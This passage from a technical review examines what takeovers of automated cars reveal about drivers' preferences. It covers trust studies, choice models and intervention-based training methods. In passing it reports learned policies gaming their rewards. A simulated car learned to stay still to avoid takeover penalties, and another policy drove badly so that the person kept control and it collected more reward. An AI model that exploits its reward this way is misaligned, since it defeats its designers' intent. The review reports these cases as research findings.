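Trust doesn't always grow with time either. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, by Qu, Zhou and colleagues, reports two simulator experiments in which trust rose during short-term use but had dropped four months later. A manufacturer that recorded only a driver's first week could therefore underestimate how often that driver will eventually intervene.

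Confidence in one's own driving should matter too, because drivers who think they are skilled will expect a better result from taking over. Ansar and Farooq provide indirect evidence. They measured "locus of control", which is how far people believe that events depend on their own actions. Drivers who attributed more to outside forces were more likely to respond slowly to a takeover request. But someone can feel in control of life in general and still be a nervous driver, and the finding is about requested takeovers, not voluntary ones.

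Interviews by Nordhoff and De Winter suggest that having passengers can make drivers less willing to let the car drive itself. An experiment could measure the effect by having the same people drive the same route alone and with passengers.

### When the car's style differs from the driver's

Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, tested whether people take over less when a car drives as they do. They used a questionnaire to find 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, and gave half of each group an aggressive simulated car and the other half a defensive one. The aggressive car averaged about 52 mph where the limit was 45 and braked almost twice as hard for junctions. Both cars could handle every situation without crashing, so all the takeovers were voluntary.

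| Average takeovers per person | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive drivers | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Defensive drivers | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Defensive drivers felt safer and more comfortable in the defensive car, and took control a third as often. When drivers took over from the aggressive car on the way to a junction, defensive drivers did so earlier, at an average of 155 metres before the stop line, compared with 102 metres for aggressive drivers.

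The case for matching is much weaker among aggressive drivers. The eight aggressive drivers in the defensive car made 22 takeovers, and one of them made at least nine, all on straight road. Without that person, the group's average would be at most 1.9, slightly below the figure for aggressive drivers in the matching car. The main statistical test also seems to treat each driver's four stretches of driving as independent, which overstates how certain the result is. For one comparison, the published test value of 0.94 would normally give a p-value of about 0.35, not the reported figure below 0.05.

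Ma and Zhang also found that trust was related to takeovers through acceptance, meaning how willing drivers were to put up with the car's driving. Each extra point of acceptance on a nine-point scale went with about 21% fewer takeovers. But drivers gave these ratings after each stretch of driving, so having to take over may have lowered their acceptance.

Counting takeovers doesn't measure how strongly people intervene. In another simulator experiment, drivers pressed the brake or accelerator to show dissatisfaction with how an automated car handled junctions. A two-part model estimated whether they pressed a pedal separately from how far they pressed it. People pressed the accelerator more often and harder when the car drove conservatively, and the brake more often and harder when it drove aggressively. A mismatch between the car's style and the driver's own led people to brake more often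 but had little effect on how hard they braked.

Newer work supports part of this account. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang surveyed 204 people and again found that the effect of a car's style on trust depended on the driver's own style. The respondents didn't drive, so the survey doesn't replicate the difference in takeovers. Lee and colleagues did measure takeovers in a simulator, but their results suggest that matching a driver's stated preference isn't always the best way to reduce takeovers.

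### The same wishes, different records

Suppose three drivers want their car to brake earlier for queues. Each assigns a penalty of 10 points to late braking and 2 points to a takeover, so each takes over when the chance of late braking seems higher than 20%. The three drivers meet the same 100 queues.

| Driver | Estimated chance of late braking | Queues at which the driver is watching in time | Takeovers |
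|---|---|---|---|
| Wary and attentive | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| Wary but often distracted | 30% | 50 | 50 |
| Trusting and attentive | 15% | 90 | 0 |

Anyone who judged these three drivers by their takeovers would conclude that the first disliked the car's braking most and that the third was happy with it. Real drivers are less consistent, but differences in trust and attention would affect their takeover records in the same way.

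## What can be inferred from a takeover about preferences

The three drivers in the last example all wanted earlier braking, yet they took over 90, 50 and 0 times. To work back from takeovers to preferences, a researcher needs a model of how a preference leads to a takeover. A simple one is

chance of a takeover = 1 / (1 + e^(−(bD − c)))

D is how much better the driver rates their own action than the car's, in reward-function points. b is how reliably the driver acts on that difference, and c is how much the driver is deterred from acting by things such as effort, risk or the nuisance of switching the system back on. This is the curve from the cut-in example, with bD − c as the log-odds, so the chance of a takeover is 50% when bD equals c.

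The 100-metre bend shows how a log can be used as evidence of a driver's preferences. The reward function for that bend subtracted the time taken and w times the square of the sideways acceleration. A driver who presses the accelerator to take the bend at 60 km/h instead of the car's 50 saves 1.2 seconds but loses about 4w points for the extra sideways acceleration, so D = 1.2 − 4w. Suppose b is 2 and c is 1.

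| | Driver with w = 0.1 | Driver with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Chance of pressing | 65% | 7% |
| Chance of not pressing | 35% | 93% |

The first driver is about nine times as likely as the second to press on a given morning, and the second is about 2.6 times as likely not to. If the log shows presses on four mornings out of five, multiplying the ratios for all five mornings gives odds of nearly 3,000 to 1 in favour of w = 0.1. The probability of the whole record given a particular w is called the likelihood of that w. The researcher chooses the w with the highest likelihood, or combines the likelihood with expectations based on other drivers.

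The multiplication assumes that each morning is independent evidence. If the map has the wrong speed limit for that bend, the driver presses for the same unrelated reason every day, and 3,000 to 1 greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Where the idea comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that gives every action zero points fits any behaviour, so researchers added rules for choosing among them. Later versions assume that people usually, but not always, pick the better option, and so assign a probability to each observed action.

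Most of this work used demonstrations, in which a person shows the whole task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the reasoning to almost anything a person does around a robot. The researcher specifies which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. The chance of choosing an option is then proportional to e^(β × its reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher reward. With an off switch, the person can let the robot carry on or switch it off, so that it stays where it is. With two options, the formula reduces to the curve above, with β in place of b and no penalty for acting.

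The closest published model to the takeover formula is in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025). Its simulated supervisor compares their own action with what the robot seems likely to do, and intervenes when the gap is large enough to justify the effort c. (The curve is based on the normal distribution, which makes little practical difference.) Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise a real robot arm as it put a block through a hole. The model predicted when they would intervene better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did. But the researchers chose c by hand for each task, so the result doesn't show that anyone can measure c from a record of interventions.

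### Two drivers with the same takeover rate

Suppose that in a given situation one driver has bD = 3 and c = 4, and another has bD = 1 and c = 2. For both, bD − c is −1, so both take over 27% of the time. The first driver objects more strongly to the car's driving but finds taking over more burdensome, and no amount of data from this one situation can distinguish the two drivers.

Data from other situations can, as long as c stays fixed.

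| Size of D | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 8% | 18% |
| Original | 27% | 27% |
| Double the original | 88% | 50% |

In 20 situations of the last kind, the first driver would take over about 18 times and the second about 10, which is usually enough to tell them apart. A manufacturer with logs that cover a range of gaps and closing speeds therefore knows much more about drivers' preferences than one with the same number of takeovers at a single junction.

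But c may change along with D. A driver who sees a serious situation developing may already have a foot over the brake, so braking takes less effort. If the second driver's c fell from 2 to 0 in the situations where D doubled, that driver would also take over 88% of the time, and the two records would match again. Bigger corrections also take more effort. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the person's path and the robot's.

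How readily people intervene can also depend on how well the machine usually performs. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the others. People let fewer of the competent robot's mistakes pass, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and let more pass. They failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's mistakes, compared with 11.3% of the weak robot's. They also corrected the competent robot in 9.8% of the trials where it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot.

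Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If drivers do the same, a software update that improves the car could lead them to take over for small faults they used to ignore. Under a model with a fixed c, this would look like a change in what they want. However, a slow robot arm is very different from a car, and the rate of unnecessary corrections varied so much between people that a few of them may account for much of the difference.

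Even with a fixed c, researchers can't infer from takeovers how strongly a driver feels. A driver who cares twice as much about everything but acts on it half as reliably has the same bD in every situation, and so leaves the same record. Researchers usually fix one weight and measure the others against it, as in the bend example, where each second counts as one point. They can then learn how much time a driver would give up for a gentler bend, but not whether this driver minds harsh bends more than another driver does.

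### Beliefs about what the car will do

D depends on what the driver saw and what they expected the car to do next. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) acknowledges that its simpler models gave the person access to the robot's planned path, which real people have to guess. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model includes such a guess, but they assume it is accurate and list this as a limitation.

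Takeovers caused by a wrong belief about the car can look exactly like takeovers caused by a preference. Suppose one driver thinks there is a 40% chance that the car will brake late for a queue and would mind this by 10 points. Another thinks the chance is 10% but would mind by 40 points. The expected D is 4 for both, so with b = 1 and c = 4, both take over at half the queues. If the true chance is 10% and both drivers learn this, the first driver's expected D falls to 1 and their takeover rate to 5%, while the second driver's D and takeover rate stay the same. Earlier braking would suit the second driver, but the first mostly needed better information about the car.

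The log sometimes helps show whether the driver misjudged what the car would do or wanted it to drive differently. If the log includes the acceleration the software was commanding, a researcher can check whether the car had already started to brake when the driver took over. If it had, the driver may have wrongly expected it not to brake, but may also have wanted firmer braking.

A display of the car's intentions would reduce how much drivers have to guess. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor of a simulated car sees its predicted path and steps in if the path leads to a crash or off the road. The prediction assumes that the car will repeat its current action, so it isn't exactly the car's plan. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot helped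 to assemble a chair. When a display showed people what the robot had learned, in every trial they corrected the part of the task it was actually doing. An experiment that switched such a display on and off for the same drivers could estimate how many takeovers come from wrong expectations.

Beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences when people compare clips of behaviour, because people may be judging what they think would happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) is about separating goals from beliefs in such choices.

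### When drivers act

The formula compares two actions at one moment, but people seem to judge how things have been going recently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks, and trained software to estimate how promising any state of the task was. By that estimate, when people intervened, the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as when they didn't. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground over the preceding steps.

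A driver might likewise tolerate a car hesitating at a roundabout for two seconds but press the accelerator after four, although the car is doing the same thing at both times. A researcher who calculated D only at the moment of the press would not see what set it apart from earlier moments. Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced this single-moment comparison with a rule that makes intervention more likely when recent progress falls below a threshold. Simulations using this rule ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people did.

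Two other studies, both based on recordings of 120 people correcting a real robot arm, also find that the history matters. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a model that tracked seven features of the robot's motion over time predicted corrections better than one that used a single score for its efficiency. Many people waited until the robot had almost finished, and these late corrections were harder to predict and less informative.

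*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 of the corrections to compare what can be learned from their content and from their timing. One model learned from the movement before the correction, on the assumption that the person was growing less satisfied at each step. Its predictions of when the person would step in were off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for models that learned only from the correction itself. The correction was better evidence than the earlier movement of where the person wanted the block to go. The models worked about as well for people they hadn't been trained on, but everybody had the same instructions about which hole to fill, so this doesn't show that the models would work for drivers with different preferences.

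A takeover is also weaker evidence of a preference when the driver has little time to choose. Zhang and colleagues conclude from experiments with drivers who received suggestions from the car that people need more than about 3.5 seconds to choose in line with the rated gains and losses. In the rapid-closing takeovers in ADAS-TO, the time to collision fell to a median of 2.5 seconds, so some of those drivers probably had too little time for a considered choice. We can reasonably infer from their braking that they didn't want to crash, but we can infer little about how much room they normally like.

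### Correction or escape

A driver who takes over late may only be recovering from the car's mistake. Suppose a car is late to brake, so the driver takes over and brakes at 5 m/s² to stop behind a queue. The driver might have preferred to brake gently three seconds earlier, but that was no longer possible at the takeover. The cautious inference is only that the driver preferred this stop to what the car was about to do. A researcher who treats the stop as a demonstration assumes that the driver preferred it to every other way of stopping, and might wrongly conclude that the driver likes to brake at 5 m/s².

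In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the two researchers disagree about the driver's options. The cautious one assumes the driver chose between two paths, while the bolder one assumes the driver chose among all of them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher can't observe which options a person had in mind and may guess wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald take the cautious view and treat a correction as an acceptable recovery, not necessarily an ideal one.

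Even the cautious comparison can be wrong if the driver panics or misjudges the situation. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections often failed to improve the robot's position, and that the same kind of task went better when they demonstrated it from start to finish. The study measured success at the task, so a correction could score badly and still be what the person wanted. Some people also had a different method in mind, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Drivers could similarly disagree about whether to wait behind a parked van or pull out around it.

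A learning method can also infer too much from one correction. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) criticises a standard method that adjusts the reward weights after each correction and then treats them as the person's exact preferences. Keeping a range of plausible weights avoids this. After one press at the bend, for example, w = 0.1 would be more likely than w = 0.5, but both would remain possible.

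### Reasons missing from the reward function

Most corrections change several things at once. If a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car also moves off the centre of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle. In the basic method that Abi Nader and colleagues describe, the software changes the weight of every feature that the correction affected. The new weights could therefore imply that the driver dislikes cones, doesn't care about lane position and likes puddles. Corrections in other places would help, because steering away from a cone won't always take the car towards a puddle.

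More data won't reveal why a driver took over if the reward function has no feature for the real reason. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that even methods that track their uncertainty generally assume that what the person wants is among the possibilities they consider. One example is the Tesla driver who switched off the automation to avoid an embarrassing turn in front of a woman with a dog. A reward function with terms only for speed, comfort and distance to pedestrians would treat this takeover as a wish for more distance.

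In such cases, extra feedback can make the result worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested a method that accounted for two features of a task but not a third. Its performance fell as simulated people answered more questions, because it treated answers about the missing feature as answers about the other two.

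The model of how people reason can be wrong too. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) estimated reward weights from recordings of drivers at a forced merge, where each driver has to anticipate the other. An existing method that assigned the two drivers their roles in advance gave weights that varied widely over 15 runs with different starting values. The new method assumed that drivers could differ in how far they thought ahead, and it explained the recorded driving better.

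### Whether leaving the car alone means approval

Drivers leave the automation alone far more often than they take over, so it matters how we interpret the periods without a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat them as evidence that the robot's actions were already good enough. This is a weaker claim than saying that the driver approved of the actions, and according to the takeover formula it is roughly right for an attentive driver. The driver with bD = 3 and c = 4 prefers his or her own action but still leaves the car alone 73% of the time, because the improvement is too small to justify taking over.

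Periods without takeovers are much weaker evidence about a driver's preferences when the driver may be inattentive. Suppose one driver strongly dislikes how the car brakes for queues (bD = 6) and another is content with it (bD = 0), both with c = 4. The table shows what can be inferred from a single queue if the driver is always watching, and if there is only a 50% chance that the driver is watching in time.

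| What happens | Chance if the driver dislikes the braking | Chance if the driver is content | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, always watching | 88% | 1.8% | 49 to 1 for dislike |
| No takeover, always watching | 12% | 98.2% | 8 to 1 for content |
| Takeover, watching half the time | 44% | 0.9% | 49 to 1 for dislike |
| No takeover, watching half the time | 56% | 99.1% | 1.8 to 1 for content |

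Distraction doesn't change the evidence from a takeover, because a driver who took over must have been watching. But it weakens the evidence from a quiet queue, from 8 to 1 down to less than 2 to 1. Ten quiet queues would still give about 300 to 1 if the driver's attention lapsed independently each time. If the driver spent the whole trip looking at a phone, ten quiet queues would provide no more evidence than one.

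A manufacturer that tries only to reduce takeovers can therefore get very bad results. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports a test in which a simulated car received a fixed penalty for every takeover during training and learned to stay at its starting point. When the researchers instead based the penalty on how far the car's action differed from the person's, the penalty fell and the car learned to drive.

### Adding other evidence

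Asking a driver which of two ways of braking is better removes most of the burden of acting. If c is zero and b is the same as at the wheel, the first driver in the example of equal takeover rates would choose their own way of braking 95% of the time (bD = 3), and the second 73% of the time (bD = 1). A few dozen answers could therefore distinguish drivers who take over equally often. The weak point is the assumption about b, because people may be more consistent at home than in traffic, or may not know what they would want on the road.

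Asking for the reason also helps. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, had people choose between two ways of driving and then name the feature that mattered most to their choice. In simulations, the second question let the software find the right weights faster, even when some answers were unreliable. Letting people skip the question when they were unsure improved the results further. However, in another of Basu's experiments, participants mostly failed to recognise their own driving style, so what drivers can report about themselves is limited.

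Abi Nader and colleagues let people explain a correction as they make it. A language model works out which features the words refer to, which way their weights should change and how clear the words were. For a feature that the driver has mentioned, the update has the form

new weight = old weight + k × (change implied by the steering) + (1 − k) × (change implied by the words)

if the driver's earlier weight has a typical uncertainty of 1. After a clear remark such as "stay away from the cones", k might be 0.1, so the words decide most of the change. After a vague "be careful", it might be 0.9. Features that the driver didn't mention hardly change at all, which prevents the accidental lesson about puddles. With a simulated driver on a road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 when the software used steering alone.

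Fifteen people then tried the system in a driving simulator with a steering wheel. The software learned more accurately from steering and speech together than from steering alone, and people found the combination easier to understand, though not significantly easier to use. Abi Nader and colleagues showed the participants how the car should drive and asked them to teach it to drive that way. The experiment therefore shows that people can communicate an assigned preference through steering and speech, but not how well the method would discover their own preferences.

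Researchers can include attention directly in the calculation. If a cabin camera suggests a 50% chance that the driver was watching the road, they can multiply the chance of a takeover by 0.5, as in the table of quiet queues. The estimate will be rough, because someone can face the road while thinking about something else, but it is better than assuming that every driver watches all the time.

Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, as we did with the evidence from five mornings in the bend example. A manufacturer could combine takeovers, set-speed changes, answers to questions and ordinary manual driving into one estimate of a driver's preferences. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. They also propose learning from which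 kind of feedback a person chooses to give. A driver who brakes when lowering the set speed would have been easy may object to something more immediate than the car's general pace.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the preferences are known, and a shared cause such as a wrong speed limit breaks this condition. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, learning can produce a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. They add that designers of safety-critical systems such as cars might need to set some constraints that such learning cannot change.

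## Training a driving policy with a human ready to intervene

The methods in the last section estimate what a driver wants, and an engineer then has to build a policy around that estimate. Other methods skip the estimate and train the policy directly on the interventions of a person who supervises it while it drives, usually in a simulator. Training can work in minutes, but every such method relies on an assumption about why the person intervened.

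### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains a policy on recordings of people driving. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. If the policy drifts towards the kerb, it soon reaches a position that no recording covers, and its next action is likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the recorded situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it drives by itself. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to further errors.

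Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. Train a policy on an expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The policy then has examples from the situations its own errors lead to. If the expert can recover from any single error with only a small, fixed number of further mistakes, the policy's total number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

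Step 3 is awkward for a human expert, who has to give steering commands for a car that isn't obeying them. In a variant of DAgger, control switches at random between the person and the policy. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this feels like a lag in the controls, which can lead people to overcorrect and spoil the training data. In its human-gated version, the person decides when to take over, keeps full control until the car is safe, and then hands control back. Only the person's actions during these takeovers become new training data.

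Kelly and colleagues tested this with a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. One person supervised through a second steering wheel and pedals while a safety driver watched the real road. On five test layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers acknowledge that this is too little driving to rank the methods firmly.

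The researchers also used the takeovers to estimate when the policy was unreliable. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the software recorded how much their outputs differed each time the person took over. The researchers set a danger threshold at the average difference for the later takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it.

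HG-DAgger trains a policy to recover but doesn't directly train it to avoid situations that require recovery. A policy could copy every correction perfectly and still keep drifting towards the kerb. The next four methods are meant to fix this by also learning from what the car was doing before or at the takeover. To compare them, suppose again that a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s. The policy keeps its speed, and the supervisor takes over and brakes.

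### Expert Intervention Learning: good enough until someone steps in

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Learning from Interventions* and developed it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). The policy assigns a cost Q to each action and picks the cheapest. The software sorts the recorded actions into three groups, and training reduces a penalty for each:

| Recorded action | Goal | Penalty |
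|---|---|---|
| Policy's action well before a takeover, or with no takeover | "Good enough": cost no higher than a threshold B | max(0, Q − B) |
| Policy's action shortly before a takeover | "Bad": cost above B | max(0, B − Q) |
| Person's action during a takeover | Cheaper than every alternative | Sum of max(0, Q − Q of the alternative) |

Engineers can also mark the first moments of the takeover as bad, because the car may still be in a poor position even though the person is now doing the right thing.

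Suppose B is 0, and the policy assigns a cost of −0.4 to keeping its speed and 0.2 to braking. Keeping speed just before the takeover was bad, but its cost is 0.4 below B, so the penalty is 0.4. Braking should have had a lower cost than keeping speed, but its cost is 0.6 higher, which adds 0.6. Training reduces the total penalty by raising the cost of keeping speed and lowering the cost of braking.

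The method assumes that the person takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough, and never before. The car only has to drive well enough that the person leaves it alone, even if the person would drive differently. This fits many drivers' attitude to cruise control, but the method also treats whatever the car did while the driver wasn't looking as approved.

Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. With their method, the car stopped colliding after 311 samples of human control. With HG-DAgger it needed 223, and with behavioural cloning it was still colliding after 1,680. The extra samples compared with HG-DAgger seem to have been worthwhile, because the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its steering was about 60% jerkier on the researchers' measure, probably because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries.

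### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

As the last section explained, a late takeover may only be an escape, which a policy shouldn't copy. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore learn from the person's decision to intervene and don't require the correction itself to be a good one. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the action immediately before an intervention and 0 to everything else. Reinforcement learning then updates the value of each action:

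value = reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant consequences count for less.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the last action before the supervisor brakes has a value of −1. The action before it has a value of −0.9, and the one before that −0.81, if nothing the car did afterwards could have prevented the takeover. Braking at that earlier point has a value of 0 if it would have prevented the takeover and no other takeover followed. The policy therefore learns to brake earlier than the supervisor did.

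The supervisor doesn't need to drive well but must be able to tell when the policy is doing badly. In simulations, Luo and colleagues used a supervisor that stepped in 95% of the time when its own action was better than the policy's by more than a set margin, and 5% of the time otherwise. In one task, a simulated robot learned to walk from a supervisor that scored only about 20% as high as an expert. The robot reached 103% of the expert's score when trained with RLIF and 12% with HG-DAgger. When the supervisor stepped in at random, the score with RLIF fell to 19%.

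None of these tests involved driving, but the random supervisor is relevant to it. If people take over for reasons unrelated to how the car drives, RLIF penalises actions that were fine. RLIF also needs supervisors who intervene when the car drives too cautiously. Otherwise the car could avoid all penalties by staying still, as a simulated car did in the HAIM-DRL test described earlier.

### Proxy value propagation: scoring both actions

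At a takeover, the software knows what the person did and what the policy would have done. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train a network to give the first a value of +1 and the second a value of −1. (The method first appeared in 2023. Unlike in Expert Intervention Learning, a high Q is good here.) The loss for each moment of human control is

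(Q of the person's action − 1)² + (Q of the rejected action + 1)²

If the network assigns a value of 0.3 to braking and 0.2 to keeping speed, the loss is 0.49 + 1.44 = 1.93. Most of the loss comes from keeping speed, so the network will mainly learn to lower that action's value.

Moments without a takeover have no such label. For these, the method uses RLIF's update formula with the reward always set to zero, so that the labels spread to earlier situations. In one driving test, the policy reached its destination 86% of the time with this step and 22% without it.

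Under this formula, if braking is worth 1 at the moment of the takeover, the action that led to that moment gets a value of γ, which is nearly as high, whereas RLIF would penalise it. Proxy value propagation discourages that action only if the network treats the earlier situation as similar to the one in which the person rejected keeping speed.

Peng and colleagues also tried a more obvious design, which gave the policy a reward of +1 whenever the person was in control. The policy learned nothing useful, because it could collect the most reward by driving badly so that the person always took over.

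The method assumes that people always demonstrate the action they want, that they watch the whole time, and that when they don't intervene, the car is driving the way they prefer.

### Predictive Preference Learning: extending the correction

A policy that needs correcting now will probably need the same correction a moment later. But once the person takes over, the car never reaches the situations that would have followed, so the other methods have no examples from them. In Predictive Preference Learning, published in October 2025, Cai and colleagues use predicted situations as examples instead.

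In their driving tests, the software predicts where the car would have been over the next four steps of 0.1 seconds. In the example, the gap would have shrunk from 40 metres to 39.5, 39, 38.5 and 38. The software records that braking is better than keeping speed in all five situations. For each one, the loss is

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−βx))), where x = log(probability of the person's action / probability of the rejected action)

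The probabilities are those the policy gives to each action, and β is 0.1. If the policy gives braking a 10% chance and keeping speed 80%, the loss is 0.80. If training reversed these probabilities, the loss would be 0.59. A second term, −log(probability of the person's action), trains the policy to imitate the person in the situation that actually occurred. The same reversal would lower this term from 2.30 to 0.22. In tests with a simulated expert, the success rate was 81% with both terms, 42% with imitation alone and 4% with the preference term alone.

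The main assumption is that the person's correction would still have been right 0.4 seconds later. This is reasonable for braking behind a slower car but less so for steering round an obstacle, where the correct steering angle changes quickly. Predicting further ahead covers more of the situations the policy might meet but makes the copied correction less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for both effects, and predicting four steps ahead worked best in their tests.

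### Driving experiments

Cai and colleagues compared the methods in MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car must get through heavy traffic and around obstacles to reach its destination. The supervisors were five university students with driving licences and experience of video games. They saw the car's predicted path on a screen and took over with a gamepad. Each policy that learned from interventions trained for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with Predictive Preference Learning. Behavioural cloning learned from 20,000 steps of human driving. Each policy then drove alone on roads it had not trained on.

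| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

The researchers also replaced the students with an expert, a neural network that had already learned to drive. This expert took over when the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. The new policy reached an 80% success rate after 6,000 steps, 1,200 of them under the expert's control. The expert succeeded 83% of the time.

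Expert Intervention Learning's idea may still be sound despite its 1% in MetaDrive, because the problem there was much harder than in the original test. In that test, a small car chose among 64 preset manoeuvres and judged them by a handful of features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In MetaDrive, the policy had 10,000 steps to learn to set the steering and acceleration directly from 259 inputs.

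Proxy value propagation also does better with more training time. In its own MetaDrive tests, again with five students, it succeeded 86% of the time after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them under human control. HG-DAgger succeeded 4.5% of the time with 39,000 steps of human control. In CARLA, another driving simulator, proxy value propagation reached 73% with 6,600 steps of human control, compared with 47% for HG-DAgger. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best version of each policy saved during training. They also repeated some of the rival methods less often because human supervisors' time was limited.

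Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added an imitation term to proxy value propagation. In MetaDrive with a simulated expert, this needed less intervention than proxy value propagation alone. They then trained two real robots, one four-legged and one wheeled, with about seven minutes of supervision per task. In a corridor with obstacles and people walking, the new method succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 25% to 60% for behavioural cloning. The method worked directly from camera and depth images, so it can cope with real sensors. But a robot in a corridor can stop when it is unsure, which a car on a motorway can't safely do.

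### Supervisors who make mistakes

Researchers have tested some kinds of imperfect supervision, mostly with simulated supervisors whose faults they can control. Spencer and colleagues varied how bad the driving had to be before a simulated supervisor stepped in, and got the best results with an intermediate threshold. A supervisor that stepped in too readily did more of the driving itself and kept the policy out of the situations it most needed to learn from. The policy also had too little to learn from when the supervisor almost never stepped in.

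Spencer and colleagues also tried an inconsistent supervisor in a racing game, a neural network that often gave very different ratings to similar-looking situations. As a result, the software labelled some bad situations as good enough and some good ones as bad. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human might have a similar effect. A group of drivers with different tastes could also produce contradictory labels, even if each driver were consistent.

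Missed mistakes can matter more than clumsy corrections. Peng and colleagues prove that, during supervised driving, the average share of steps with an undesired action is at most

κ + ε × ψ

Here κ is the chance at each step that the policy does something undesired and the person lets it pass, ε is the chance that the person's action is undesired, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. Suppose the person drives 30% of the time and gets 1% of actions wrong. If κ is 0.1%, the limit is 0.4%. If the person is often distracted and κ rises to 5%, the limit rises to 5.3%. Doubling the person's error rate to 2% would add only 0.3 percentage points.

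The formula covers only what happens during training, but mistakes the person misses also do lasting damage, because the software stores them as driving the person accepted. RLIF can work despite bad corrections, but it can't fix this problem, and its results got worse as Luo and colleagues made the simulated supervisor's judgement less accurate. The choice model that Korkmaz and Bıyık use might help if it also accounted for attention, as described in the last section.

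### Why ordinary drivers are different

The students in these experiments only had to supervise the policy. In the proxy value study, each session lasted at most an hour, with at least three hours of rest before the next. The policies were also poor at first, so supervisors often had to take over. With proxy value propagation, they were in control for more than a third of the training steps. By contrast, owners of partly automated cars supervise a usually competent system for years, often while thinking about something else. Kelly and colleagues warned in 2018 that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger.

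Even willing supervisors in the proxy value study found it exhausting to monitor policies that varied their actions randomly, because the car kept twitching. In CARLA, adding this variation cut the success rate from 73% to 20%. A customer who found a car that tiring would probably switch the system off, and the manufacturer would get no more data from them.

Ordinary drivers also take over for more reasons than the students did. The students had instructions to step in when the car was in danger, broke a traffic rule or did something they wouldn't have done. In the Cadillac study, many takeovers happened because the driver wanted to leave the highway. The table shows what each method would learn from such a takeover if the car had been driving well and didn't have the driver's route.

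| Method | Effect of a takeover to leave the highway |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Teaches the policy to take that exit |
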